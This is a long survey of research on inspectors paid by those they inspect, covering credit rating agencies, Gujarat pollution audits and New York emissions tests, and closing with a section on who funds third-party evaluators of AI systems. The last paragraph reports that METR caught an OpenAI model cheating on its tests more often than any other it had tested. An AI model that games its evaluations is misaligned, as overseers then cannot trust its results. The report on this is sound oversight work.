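The criteria were even less strict than the 20 percent figure suggested. S&P had tested them on eight deals that matched its published description of a typical deal except in how diversified they were. The average AAA subordination was 18.8 percent, and it would have been lower if all eight had been well diversified. S&P used the criteria to rate about 25 deals between October 2012 and June 2014.

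This is rating inflation in the strict sense, since S&P's own evidence pointed to a tougher standard than the one it adopted. S&P neither admitted nor denied the findings about the 2012 criteria, though it made some admissions in a related order about the 2011 ratings. In January 2015, the SEC (2015) announced that S&P would pay it more than $58 million and stop rating conduit/fusion deals for a year. The cases were the SEC's first enforcement actions against a major rating agency. S&P also agreed to pay $19 million to New York and Massachusetts.

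It is harder to determine whether investors lost money because of the looser ratings. None of the fusion deals from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted when Baghai and Becker wrote in 2016. Later, a single-borrower deal backed by 1740 Broadway, a New York office building, caused the first AAA loss of its kind. The Structured Finance Association's note *Triple A Tested and Breached* (2025) quoted a Barclays analyst who expected more losses on office deals. But even a strict agency in 2014 would probably not have anticipated how the pandemic emptied offices, so these losses can't simply be blamed on lenient ratings.

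### Why the newcomers behaved differently

S&P was strict when it entered the insurance market and lenient when it returned to CMBS. Since the same agency did both, the difference comes from the incentives in the two markets, not from some agencies being more honest than others.

In insurance, customers and brokers relied on the ratings, and they could buy from another insurer. They already had A.M. Best's opinion of almost every company, so S&P's rating was useful only if it added information. S&P could start with a few strong insurers and charge them for a rating that set them apart. In CMBS, an issuer needed a second rating to sell the deal, and a looser one was worth more to the issuer because it allowed more AAA bonds. S&P also had to win back lost business in a market it was already equipped to serve.

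Issuers' ability to hide an unfavorable opinion probably mattered too. A CMBS issuer could privately learn several agencies' requirements and drop the strictest agency. An insurer could decline to buy S&P's full rating, but its A.M. Best grade remained public, and from 1991 S&P might publish an unsolicited rating anyway. Corporate bond issuers had even less room to shop for ratings, because Moody's and S&P published theirs whether or not the issuer paid. The effect of Fitch's growth in that market was small and disputed.

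These comparisons can't establish which difference mattered most, because the markets differed in several ways. Insurance went from one agency to two, for example, while corporate bonds went from two to three. Doherty and colleagues suggest that the first new competitor may improve ratings even if later ones don't.

The investors who questioned S&P's AAA ratings in July 2011 also show that users can discipline an agency when they see its reasoning and want to avoid losses. That check is probably weaker for private loans held by insurers, whose ratings may be visible only to the borrower, the lenders and regulators. An insurer generally needs less capital against a highly rated loan, so it may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does. This incentive is a reason to expect inflation in private ratings, but it doesn't prove that inflation occurs.

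## Does it matter who pays the agency?

The insurers that hired S&P in the 1990s paid for their own ratings, yet S&P graded them more strictly than A.M. Best did. Charging the companies it rates therefore doesn't always make an agency lenient. The research on Fitch can't isolate the effect of payment, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch all charged issuers throughout. A better test needs an agency that changed who paid it while its competitors stayed the same, or agencies that rated the same bonds for different customers.

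### S&P starts charging companies

Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P kept relying on investors' subscriptions until July 1974. For almost four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds for different customers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging companies, it rated the same bond lower than Moody's on average. Its ratings then rose until the difference disappeared.

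Moody's is the benchmark. A recession or a change in the kinds of companies selling bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond, so neither can easily explain why only S&P's position moved.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. Moody's did not subdivide its letter grades until 1982, so a category here is probably a whole letter, which would make the rise about 0.6 of a notch on the modern scale. That is several times the better-controlled estimates of the effect of Fitch's growth on corporate ratings. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the rise cut the yield by about 0.1 of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

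S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided its old standard was too strict, its other ratings should have risen too.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, accepts that issuer-paid ratings were more optimistic but argues that they were also better informed. A company that hires an agency may tell it things the public doesn't know. Bonsall found that more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits, and that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones.

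Both accounts could be true, since private information can make a rating more accurate while the fee pushes it upward. The pattern across bonds isn't enough to separate the two effects, because large or risky issuers may also have the most private information to share. If S&P had been too strict before 1974 because it knew too little, part of the rise in its ratings was a correction rather than inflation.

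Competition also played some part in this episode. Many bonds had only a Moody's rating, so S&P had many potential clients to win. Once issuers paid for ratings, they could reward a generous agency with their business.

Data on actual fees are rare, but *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) uses fee data for Texas municipal bonds. Issuers that paid Moody's, S&P or Fitch more than expected received better ratings, after controls for credit risk and complexity. Complexity that the controls missed is an unlikely explanation, since it should raise the fee and lower the rating. It also seems unlikely that the extra money bought more careful analysis that uncovered real strengths, since there is no clear reason such analysis would find mostly strengths.

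### Agencies that sell to subscribers

A few agencies still charge the users of ratings. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares one of them, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's, which issuers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often and was slower to identify companies at risk of default. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because frequent changes can force investors to trade. But Moody's still lagged after the paper allowed for its preference for stability.

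Rapid Ratings also ranked companies better, as measured by the accuracy ratio. This ratio is based on pairs of companies in which one defaulted and the other did not. If the defaulter had the lower rating in 85 percent of pairs and the higher one in 15 percent, the accuracy ratio is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The ratio does not measure how high or low the ratings are overall.

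The two agencies differ in their methods as well as their customers. Rapid Ratings uses a statistical model of companies' accounts, while Moody's relies on analysts and committees. The model might have done just as well if issuers had paid for it.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither way of paying produces stricter or more accurate ratings in general. They compared Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, who pays can't explain the difference between them. The clearest difference was that Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

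Averages like these could still hide leniency toward particular clients. Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a page on its website, quotes a study of this by Han Xia and Günter Strobl. They found that S&P was more likely to give a company a higher rating than Egan-Jones did when S&P had more to gain from pleasing that company. Such companies had more short-term debt, a new chief executive or finance chief, or a history of selling bonds without an S&P rating. A general difference in method between the agencies would not obviously produce this pattern. Egan-Jones has an interest in publicising the result, but it did not write the study.

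### A competitor that issuers can't hire

In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014), Xia examined how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch gained market share.

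The likely reason is that an issuer can hire Fitch but has no reason to hire Egan-Jones. When Fitch grows, S&P risks losing fees if it is strict. Egan-Jones could not take those fees, but it could embarrass S&P by noticing a problem first. In terms of Bolton and colleagues' model, an investor-paid rival raises an agency's chance of getting caught without reducing its future profit, while an issuer-paid rival reduces that profit. Xia also attributes the improvement to S&P's greater concern for its reputation.

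However, Egan-Jones did not choose companies to rate at random. Its subscribers were probably most interested in companies whose credit was changing, and S&P's analysts would have been watching those more closely anyway. S&P may also have been improving for other reasons. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings finds that issuer-paid agencies became timelier when tighter regulation threatened their market power.

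Even with these doubts, the contrast with Fitch is a good reason not to treat all competition alike. A second agency's rating seems to help when that agency doesn't need the issuer's business.

### Moody's becomes a listed company

Eric Kolchinsky and other former employees said that Moody's changed after Dun & Bradstreet spun it off as a separate company with its own shares on October 4, 2000. Issuers paid Moody's before and after the spin-off, so any change would have come from the owners' incentives.

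Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared Moody's with S&P, which remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. They looked at new corporate bonds that both agencies had rated:

| Period | Bonds | Moody's rating compared with S&P's |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 5,722 | 0.302 of a notch lower |
| 2001–2005 | 2,783 | 0.286 of a notch higher |

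The total shift was 0.588 of a notch, equivalent to about 0.13 percentage points in yield. Kedia and colleagues found no change in S&P's own ratings, so they attributed the shift to Moody's. They also found little sign that the higher ratings were better informed, since those bonds were no less likely to default.

Moody's became most generous toward large bond issuers, financial companies and large issuers of structured securities. A supplementary test on CDOs also showed that Moody's had loosened its standards relative to S&P. Kedia and colleagues think this pattern fits employees' testimony that a habit of pleasing clients began in structured finance and spread. They argue that a listed company's managers feel more pressure to raise revenue, which anyone can measure each quarter, while the quality of a rating may take years to become clear.

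The shift was larger in industries where Fitch was strong, but it also appeared where Fitch had gained least. This complicates the research on Fitch, which bought Duff & Phelps in the same year that Moody's listed its shares. If Moody's loosened its ratings most in finance, where Fitch already had a large share, some of the apparent effect of competition may come from the listing, or vice versa.

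Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single event and may have missed something else that changed at Moody's. Their data came from Mergent, whose records of S&P ratings before 2000 were incomplete, but the missing ratings would distort the comparison only if the two agencies disagreed about those bonds in an unusual way.

An agency's ownership can also create conflicts. From 2001 to 2010, the investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5 percent of Moody's. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated important companies in those two investors' portfolios more favourably than S&P or Fitch did. Charging investors for ratings would not remove this conflict.

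### The defence of issuer payment

The main argument for issuer payment is that it lets everyone see the ratings. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Mandel (2020) points out that funds and insurers use ratings to choose bonds, while households and regulators use them to check what those funds and insurers have bought. American households held less than 7 percent of corporate bonds directly in 2019, so most people depend on the second use. Public ratings also let journalists and academics examine an agency's record. Ratings sold only to subscribers would either lose these benefits or leak to people who hadn't paid, which would bring back the free-rider problem.

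Mandel also doubts that investors would want accurate ratings if they paid. A fund about to buy a bond gains from a low rating, which makes the bond cheaper. Once the fund owns the bond, it wants the agency not to downgrade it, because a downgrade makes the fund's holdings look worse to its customers and regulators.

Some evidence suggests that investors want generous ratings even before they buy. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds would like bonds with both a high yield and a good rating. The SEC raised the issue of conflicts at investor-paid agencies in January 2013, when it sanctioned Egan-Jones for material misstatements in its application for NRSRO status, according to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*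 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

Mandel's evidence that issuer-paid ratings work comes from the agencies' own reports to the SEC. It covers securities that Moody's and S&P had rated in 2006 and shows how many had defaulted by 2016:

| Grade in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default | CDOs in default |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

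Defaults rise as grades fall, so the ratings ranked risk correctly within each market. But they would also do so if an agency inflated all its ratings equally. A 22 percent default rate in the top grade is also hard to call a success, even though many of these defaults involved small losses. Despite the agencies' claim that grades were comparable across markets, high-grade mortgage securities defaulted slightly more often than CDOs rated below investment grade.

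Mandel thinks investors correct for much of the remaining bias, and cites a 2019 paper by Mathias Kronlund which found that they demand higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. Xia and Strobl, however, found no link between yields and S&P's incentives to be generous, and suggested that investors may not have noticed.

Taking away the issuer's fee would not by itself make an agency accurate. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, from stories.finance, looks at S&P between July 2007 and June 2009, when almost nobody was selling new subprime bonds or CDOs backed by them. S&P had no new fees to win in that market, yet the article argues that it kept many existing ratings too high. Whoever pays it, an agency has a reason to delay downgrades, because each one is an admission that the first rating was wrong.

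### The Franken amendment

In May 2010, the Senate voted for a more direct remedy, an amendment by Senator Al Franken. Issuers of structured securities would still pay for ratings, but a board overseen by the SEC would choose the agency that gave the first one. This would prevent agencies from winning business by being lenient and issuers from dropping a strict agency before it published a rating.

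The final Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed that July to reform financial regulation, required the SEC to study the plan before acting on it. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, Section 939F gave the SEC two years to report on whether an assignment system was feasible. The SEC then had to create one "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's design unless it found that another would serve the public better. The law set no deadline for this second step, so the SEC could put it off without openly rejecting it. CEPR's *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment*, a commentary by supporters of the plan, blames Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, for arranging the delay.

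The SEC reported in December 2012, five months late. According to Orrick, it compared an assignment system with changes to its data-sharing rule and with other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable on all three. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that SEC staff wanted more research before deciding how to proceed. An SEC advisory committee took up alternative payment models again in 2019 and 2020, but the SEC has never created the assignment system.

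Having a board assign agencies posed some real difficulties. The board would have had to set fees, and investors might have treated its choice of agency as a government endorsement. As of 2011, the three largest agencies had issued about 94 percent of outstanding structured finance ratings. If the board had spread the work evenly, many deals would have gone to firms with little experience, but favouring experience would have kept the same three agencies dominant.

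Mandel mainly objects that agencies would have no reason to work hard if they got the same business for an average job. The board could give more deals to agencies with better records, but those records take a full credit cycle to build, and the agencies would learn to game any simple measure. Still, assignment by the board should be compared with how agencies behave now. Moody's neglected its mortgage data before the crisis, even while it was competing hard for clients.

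The United States never tried assignment for ratings, so nobody can tell from rating data whether it would work. Economists have tested random assignment on environmental auditors, who also depend on the firms they inspect.

### Shared data and rotation

The SEC did adopt a milder measure in 2009, when it expanded Rule 17g-5 to stop issuers of structured securities from blocking unwanted ratings by withholding data. The rule now works as follows:

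1. An agency hired to rate a deal lists it on a password-protected website.
2. The issuer or its bank posts the information it gives the hired agency on a website of its own, both for the first rating and for later monitoring.
3. Other NRSROs can see all this if they certify to the SEC each year that they will use it only to determine or monitor ratings.

The rule is meant to make inflating a rating riskier, since another agency might publish a lower one. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) estimates that the rule covers about 1,480 new deals a year, with about two agencies rating each, and costs the industry around $14 million. Most of that pays for posting updates on some 9,250 existing deals.

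The rule's weakness is that nobody pays for the extra rating. Subscribers paid for Egan-Jones's second opinions, but an agency that uses the shared data must do the analysis at its own expense and may annoy an issuer it hopes to work for later. In its 2024 statement justifying the paperwork, the SEC says only that the rule "may promote the integrity of the credit rating process".

The European Union chose rotation for one narrow class of securities, re-securitisations, which are built from other structured securities. Under a 2013 regulation, their issuers must change agencies every four years, and the old agency must then wait up to four years before it can return. An agency that will soon lose a client has less to gain by pleasing it. But the issuer still picks the replacement, so agencies benefit from a reputation for leniency. The rule exempts small agencies and issuers that use at least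 four agencies. The EU also banned most new re-securitisations from 2019, leaving few to which the rule could apply.

### Greater liability after Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank also tried to make the agencies more liable for bad ratings. They had long argued in court that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, which forced investors to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under Section 933, investors need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The section also made it easier for the SEC to bring fraud claims against agencies.

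Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012. They found that ratings became lower without becoming better:

- The odds that a bond had a speculative rating rose by 19 percent. If 30 percent of bonds had been speculative before, that would raise the share to about 34 percent.
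- The odds of a false warning, which they define as a speculative rating on a bond that does not default within a year, rose by 84 percent.
- Bond prices had fallen by an average of 1.02 percent after a downgrade, and now fell by 0.65 percent. For share prices the drop shrank from 2.46 percent to 1.25 percent.

Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves. Courts and regulators punish an agency when a bond it rated investment-grade defaults, but nobody sues when a bond it rated speculative pays in full. An agency may then downgrade companies that don't deserve it, and investors learn to take downgrades less seriously. Suppose an agency used to downgrade 60 companies a year, of which 50 had become riskier. If it adds 30 undeserved downgrades, only 50 of the 90 downgrades are justified, so each is weaker evidence that a company has become riskier.

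The false-warning result is weaker than it looks. Most speculative bonds don't default in any given year, so the measure rises almost automatically when agencies lower their ratings. It also rises when the economy recovers and defaults become rarer. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic growth and market returns, and found no similar change in ratings around the 2001 recession in the industries where Fitch was weak. But their earlier period includes the worst of the financial crisis, when bad news of any kind might have moved prices more.

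Dodd-Frank also ended an exemption that had let companies share private information with rating agencies without making it public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) describes a study which found that companies then shared less bad news with agencies and that downgrades became less timely. Late downgrades would also move prices less, so greater liability may not fully explain the weaker price response. Bonsall thought the same flow of private information had improved issuer-paid ratings in the 1970s.

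The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The odds of a speculative rating more than doubled there. Dimitrov and colleagues infer that Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect in those industries, as Becker and Milbourn had argued. If so, an agency that cares more about its reputation may be harsher, as S&P was in countries where it dominated the market, but not necessarily more accurate.

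Harsher ratings also hurt companies. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies without ratings. These results come from corporate bonds, and greater liability might work differently for mortgage securities, which the agencies had rated too generously. *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that the act's effect on how informative ratings are depends on the complexity of the rated asset.

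The looser standard for investors' lawsuits remains law, but another part of the act has had little effect. Section 939G removed the agencies' exemption from liability as experts for misstatements in the documents a company files to sell securities. An agency takes on this liability only if it consents to the use of its rating in those documents, and in July 2010 the agencies refused. The market for new asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for structured finance. The provision remained in force for corporate bonds, but agencies can still avoid liability by withholding consent. The International Institute of Law and Finance, a non-profit group, has petitioned the SEC to clarify that the agencies are liable.

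## Experiments on inspectors hired by the firms they inspect

The evidence on credit ratings comes from business events, such as Fitch's mergers, S&P's switch to charging issuers and Moody's stock market listing, rather than from experiments. Something else may have changed at the same time as each event. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the new arrangement by chance, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike on average.

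Nobody has randomised competition among real rating agencies, and doing so would be very hard. Someone would have to choose at random which issuers a new agency could serve, and probably only a regulator could enforce that. An agency also tends to apply the same criteria to a whole class of securities. If competition in half of the market led S&P to loosen its criteria, its ratings in the other half would rise too, and comparing the halves would not reveal the effect. The results would also take years.

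Economists have run experiments on other inspectors who, like rating agencies, are chosen and paid by the firms they inspect, and on people playing the role of rating agencies in a laboratory.

### Environmental audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board.

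Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for these audits. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could charge so little only because they weren't taking all the measurements.

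Together with the Board, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they put 233 randomly chosen plants under a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the normal one:

| | Normal arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hires one | Researchers assign one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
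| Size of the fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the re-checks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants under the normal arrangement without warning the auditors, which let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

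### Fewer false reports

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19 percent of plants fell in that band and 59 percent exceeded the limit. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors were saving themselves work as well as pleasing clients.

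Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings met the standard, but only about 56 percent of re-check readings did. The gap of 29 percentage points, which consists of false passes, fell to about 5 points under the new arrangement.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms reported a reading as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new arrangement, so the arrival of more honest firms can't explain the difference. S&P also applied different standards, rating insurers strictly and commercial mortgage deals leniently.

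About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 of a standard deviation lower at plants under the new arrangement. The drop came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the Board penalized large violations much more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times.

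The pollution result is less secure than the honesty result because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the plants had a history of violations.

### A package of changes

The new arrangement changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, how much they were paid, and how their work was checked, all at the same time. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if only the payer had changed.

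The evidence on which parts of the new arrangement mattered is only suggestive. Reported pollution under the arrangement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. But every auditor in the scheme got the new pay at the same time, so this evidence is not experimental. The larger fee probably did little by itself. Honest work added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by continuing to invent readings.

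Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the re-checks. At the old price, many auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. A plan that only assigns inspectors may therefore not produce the full effect seen in Gujarat. Assigning inspectors was the core of the Franken amendment and is the idea behind some proposals for evaluating AI systems.

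The experiment took half the plants out of the competition for clients but did not vary the number of auditors. An audit firm with a local monopoly might still have sold false reports, since a plant would pay to avoid an unfavorable one.

### Rating agencies in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can vary the number of competitors directly. Rabanal and Rabanal (2015), in *Does competition affect truth-telling?*, based their experiment on the model by Bolton and colleagues. An agency receives a signal about a seller's asset. The seller doesn't know whether the asset is good or bad and can ask the agency for a report, which is blue for good and red for bad. The seller then offers the asset to a buyer, along with any report.

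In one experiment, a monopoly agency was almost three times as likely to misreport as agencies facing competition. *Does Competition Affect Truth Telling?* (Rabanal and Rud, 2018), the published version of that experiment, also reports that competition significantly reduced misreporting.

This conflicts with the usual story about rating agencies, but less with Bolton and colleagues' model, where the harm from competition comes from shopping. Suppose a monopoly lies about 30 percent of bad assets and each competing agency lies about 10 percent. A seller who can try two agencies gets at least one false "good" 19 percent of the time, so buyers are still better off than with the monopoly. With four agencies the figure is 34 percent, and the advantage is gone. (This assumes that agencies lie independently and make no honest mistakes.)

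The experiment is evidence that competition doesn't have to make raters dishonest. It is weaker evidence about the agencies before 2008, which had large clients to keep and could expect a bad rating to go undiscovered for years.

Bühren and Pleßner (2015), in *Rating Agencies – An Experimental Analysis of Their Remuneration Model*, varied who paid the rating agency. In some versions of their game the issuer paid at least part of the fee, in others the investor did, and in others only the experimenter paid. The agencies' assessments were comparable in all versions, but issuers more often betrayed investors' trust when the issuer or the investor had paid for the rating. Investors followed the agency's advice more often when they had to pay for it.

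This result is hard to reconcile with S&P's ratings in the 1970s, which rose once issuers began paying. One possible reason is that a fee does little harm unless the payer can take future business elsewhere, as S&P's new clients could. The rise in S&P's ratings was also modest, and a laboratory experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

Auction experiments have tested whether sellers gain by hiding bad news, as issuers do when they drop a low rating. Forsythe and colleagues found in 1989 that buyers gradually learned to assume the worst about anything a seller withheld, much like the rational investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's theory. But in a 2017 experiment by Penczynski and Zhang, buyers did not adjust their bids for selective disclosure, even though competition had led sellers to disclose more. Neither experiment included a rating agency, so the results are relevant to ratings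 shopping but not to catering.

### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State is the best comparison outside finance in which the level of competition varies, though it isn't an experiment. The state leaves the tests to private garages and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, and most also sell repairs, so they want customers to come back.

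Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 through 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. They found that drivers whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same site the next year. They measured competition by the number of other test sites within 0.2 miles, which averaged 1.6. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for area and year.

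Each additional nearby site raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed, about 7,000 out of 100,000 would fail. One more competitor would let 89 of those pass, or about one in 80. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first competitor seems to have had about three times the average effect.

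| Tests | Change in pass rate for each additional site nearby, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from model year 2000 or earlier | +0.254 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About zero |
| Sites open for more than a year | +0.073 |
| Sites in their first year | +0.293 |
| Sites that test only their own organisation's fleet | −0.82 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but the car must then be driven for a while before its computer completes its self-checks. The rules let older cars take the test with two self-checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. But older cars also fail more often, which gives mechanics more opportunities for leniency of any kind.

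Competition should not affect fleet sites, which have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues take the absence of extra leniency there as a sign that competition, rather than crowding in general, raised pass rates elsewhere. But pass rates at fleet sites fell where there were more sites nearby, by about nine times as much as they rose overall. Competition can't explain that fall, so crowded areas must differ in some way the controls don't capture.

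New sites were probably stricter than established garages in most places, although Bennett and colleagues also describe them as leading a "race to the bottom" because their pass rates rose fastest with competition. Their estimates imply that a new site with no competitors nearby had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. New sites became more lenient than established ones only with five or more competitors nearby, and 94 percent of all sites had four or fewer.

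Bennett and colleagues warn that their results are not definitive evidence of cause and effect. Garages choose where to open, just as Fitch chose which industries to pursue. Still, their sample is much larger than in any study of ratings, and their results agree with Becker and Milbourn's that competition made inspectors slightly more lenient.

### Why bonds are harder to check

In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's reading by repeating it at the same pipe, typically ten days later. A credit rating is a forecast, and testing it takes years and many bonds. Suppose an agency claims that each of 100 bonds has a 2 percent chance of default when the true chance is 4 percent. On average, four will default. But even if the true chance were 2 percent and defaults were independent, four or more would default 14 percent of the time. In a recession, when defaults come together, it would be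 even harder to tell inflated ratings from bad luck. Paying for accuracy may have been one of the most useful parts of the Gujarat package, but it would be the hardest part to copy for ratings.

A regulator could still pay someone with no interest in the deal to repeat the analysis. S&P's monitoring team did something like this when it applied the same model to CDOs that colleagues had just rated, and reached stricter figures. Random re-checks would catch an agency that departed from its published method, but not a method that was wrong about how far house prices could fall together.

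Rating a complicated security also takes more judgement than sampling waste water, so an inflated result is easier to defend and a newly assigned agency takes longer to learn the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. They expect inspectors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputation than Gujarat's many small audit firms did, but recent American experience makes them doubt that reputation is enough without oversight.

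Gujarat's normal arrangement suggests that milder safeguards may not be enough. The rules already required the Board to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to disqualify dishonest auditors, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still filed false reports under these rules, the last of which resembles the European Union's rotation rule for rating agencies.

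## Who hires and pays the evaluators of AI systems

Before releasing a new AI model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also let some outsiders, known as third-party evaluators, run their own tests or review the company's safety work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Most of this work is voluntary, so the developer usually decides who does it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now pick their own.

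A fee is only one possible tie between an evaluator and a developer. Some evaluators refuse fees but use the developer's models for free, and none of them can test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. Their donors may own shares in AI companies, and their staff may hope to work for one.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it does need their cooperation to test a model before release. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before the launch, according to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

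Nobody needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI, the American institute, has evaluated models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for download. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, lists that evaluation among the assessments that don't rely on a company's secrets.

Government institutes also shape private evaluation. AISI and its counterparts in other countries have agreed on their first guidance on good evaluation practice, partly to support third-party evaluators. Some public bodies also pay those evaluators.

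### Non-profits that live mainly on donations

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, many individuals, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

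METR does accept free use of developers' models. It calls the amount significant but doesn't put a value on it. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it must hire people who might otherwise work for developers, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. An evaluator that turns down fees therefore needs donors who can fund such salaries.

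In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR 2026). METR still reported catching the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. OpenAI evidently approved at least one unflattering result, but readers can't know whether it asked METR to remove others.

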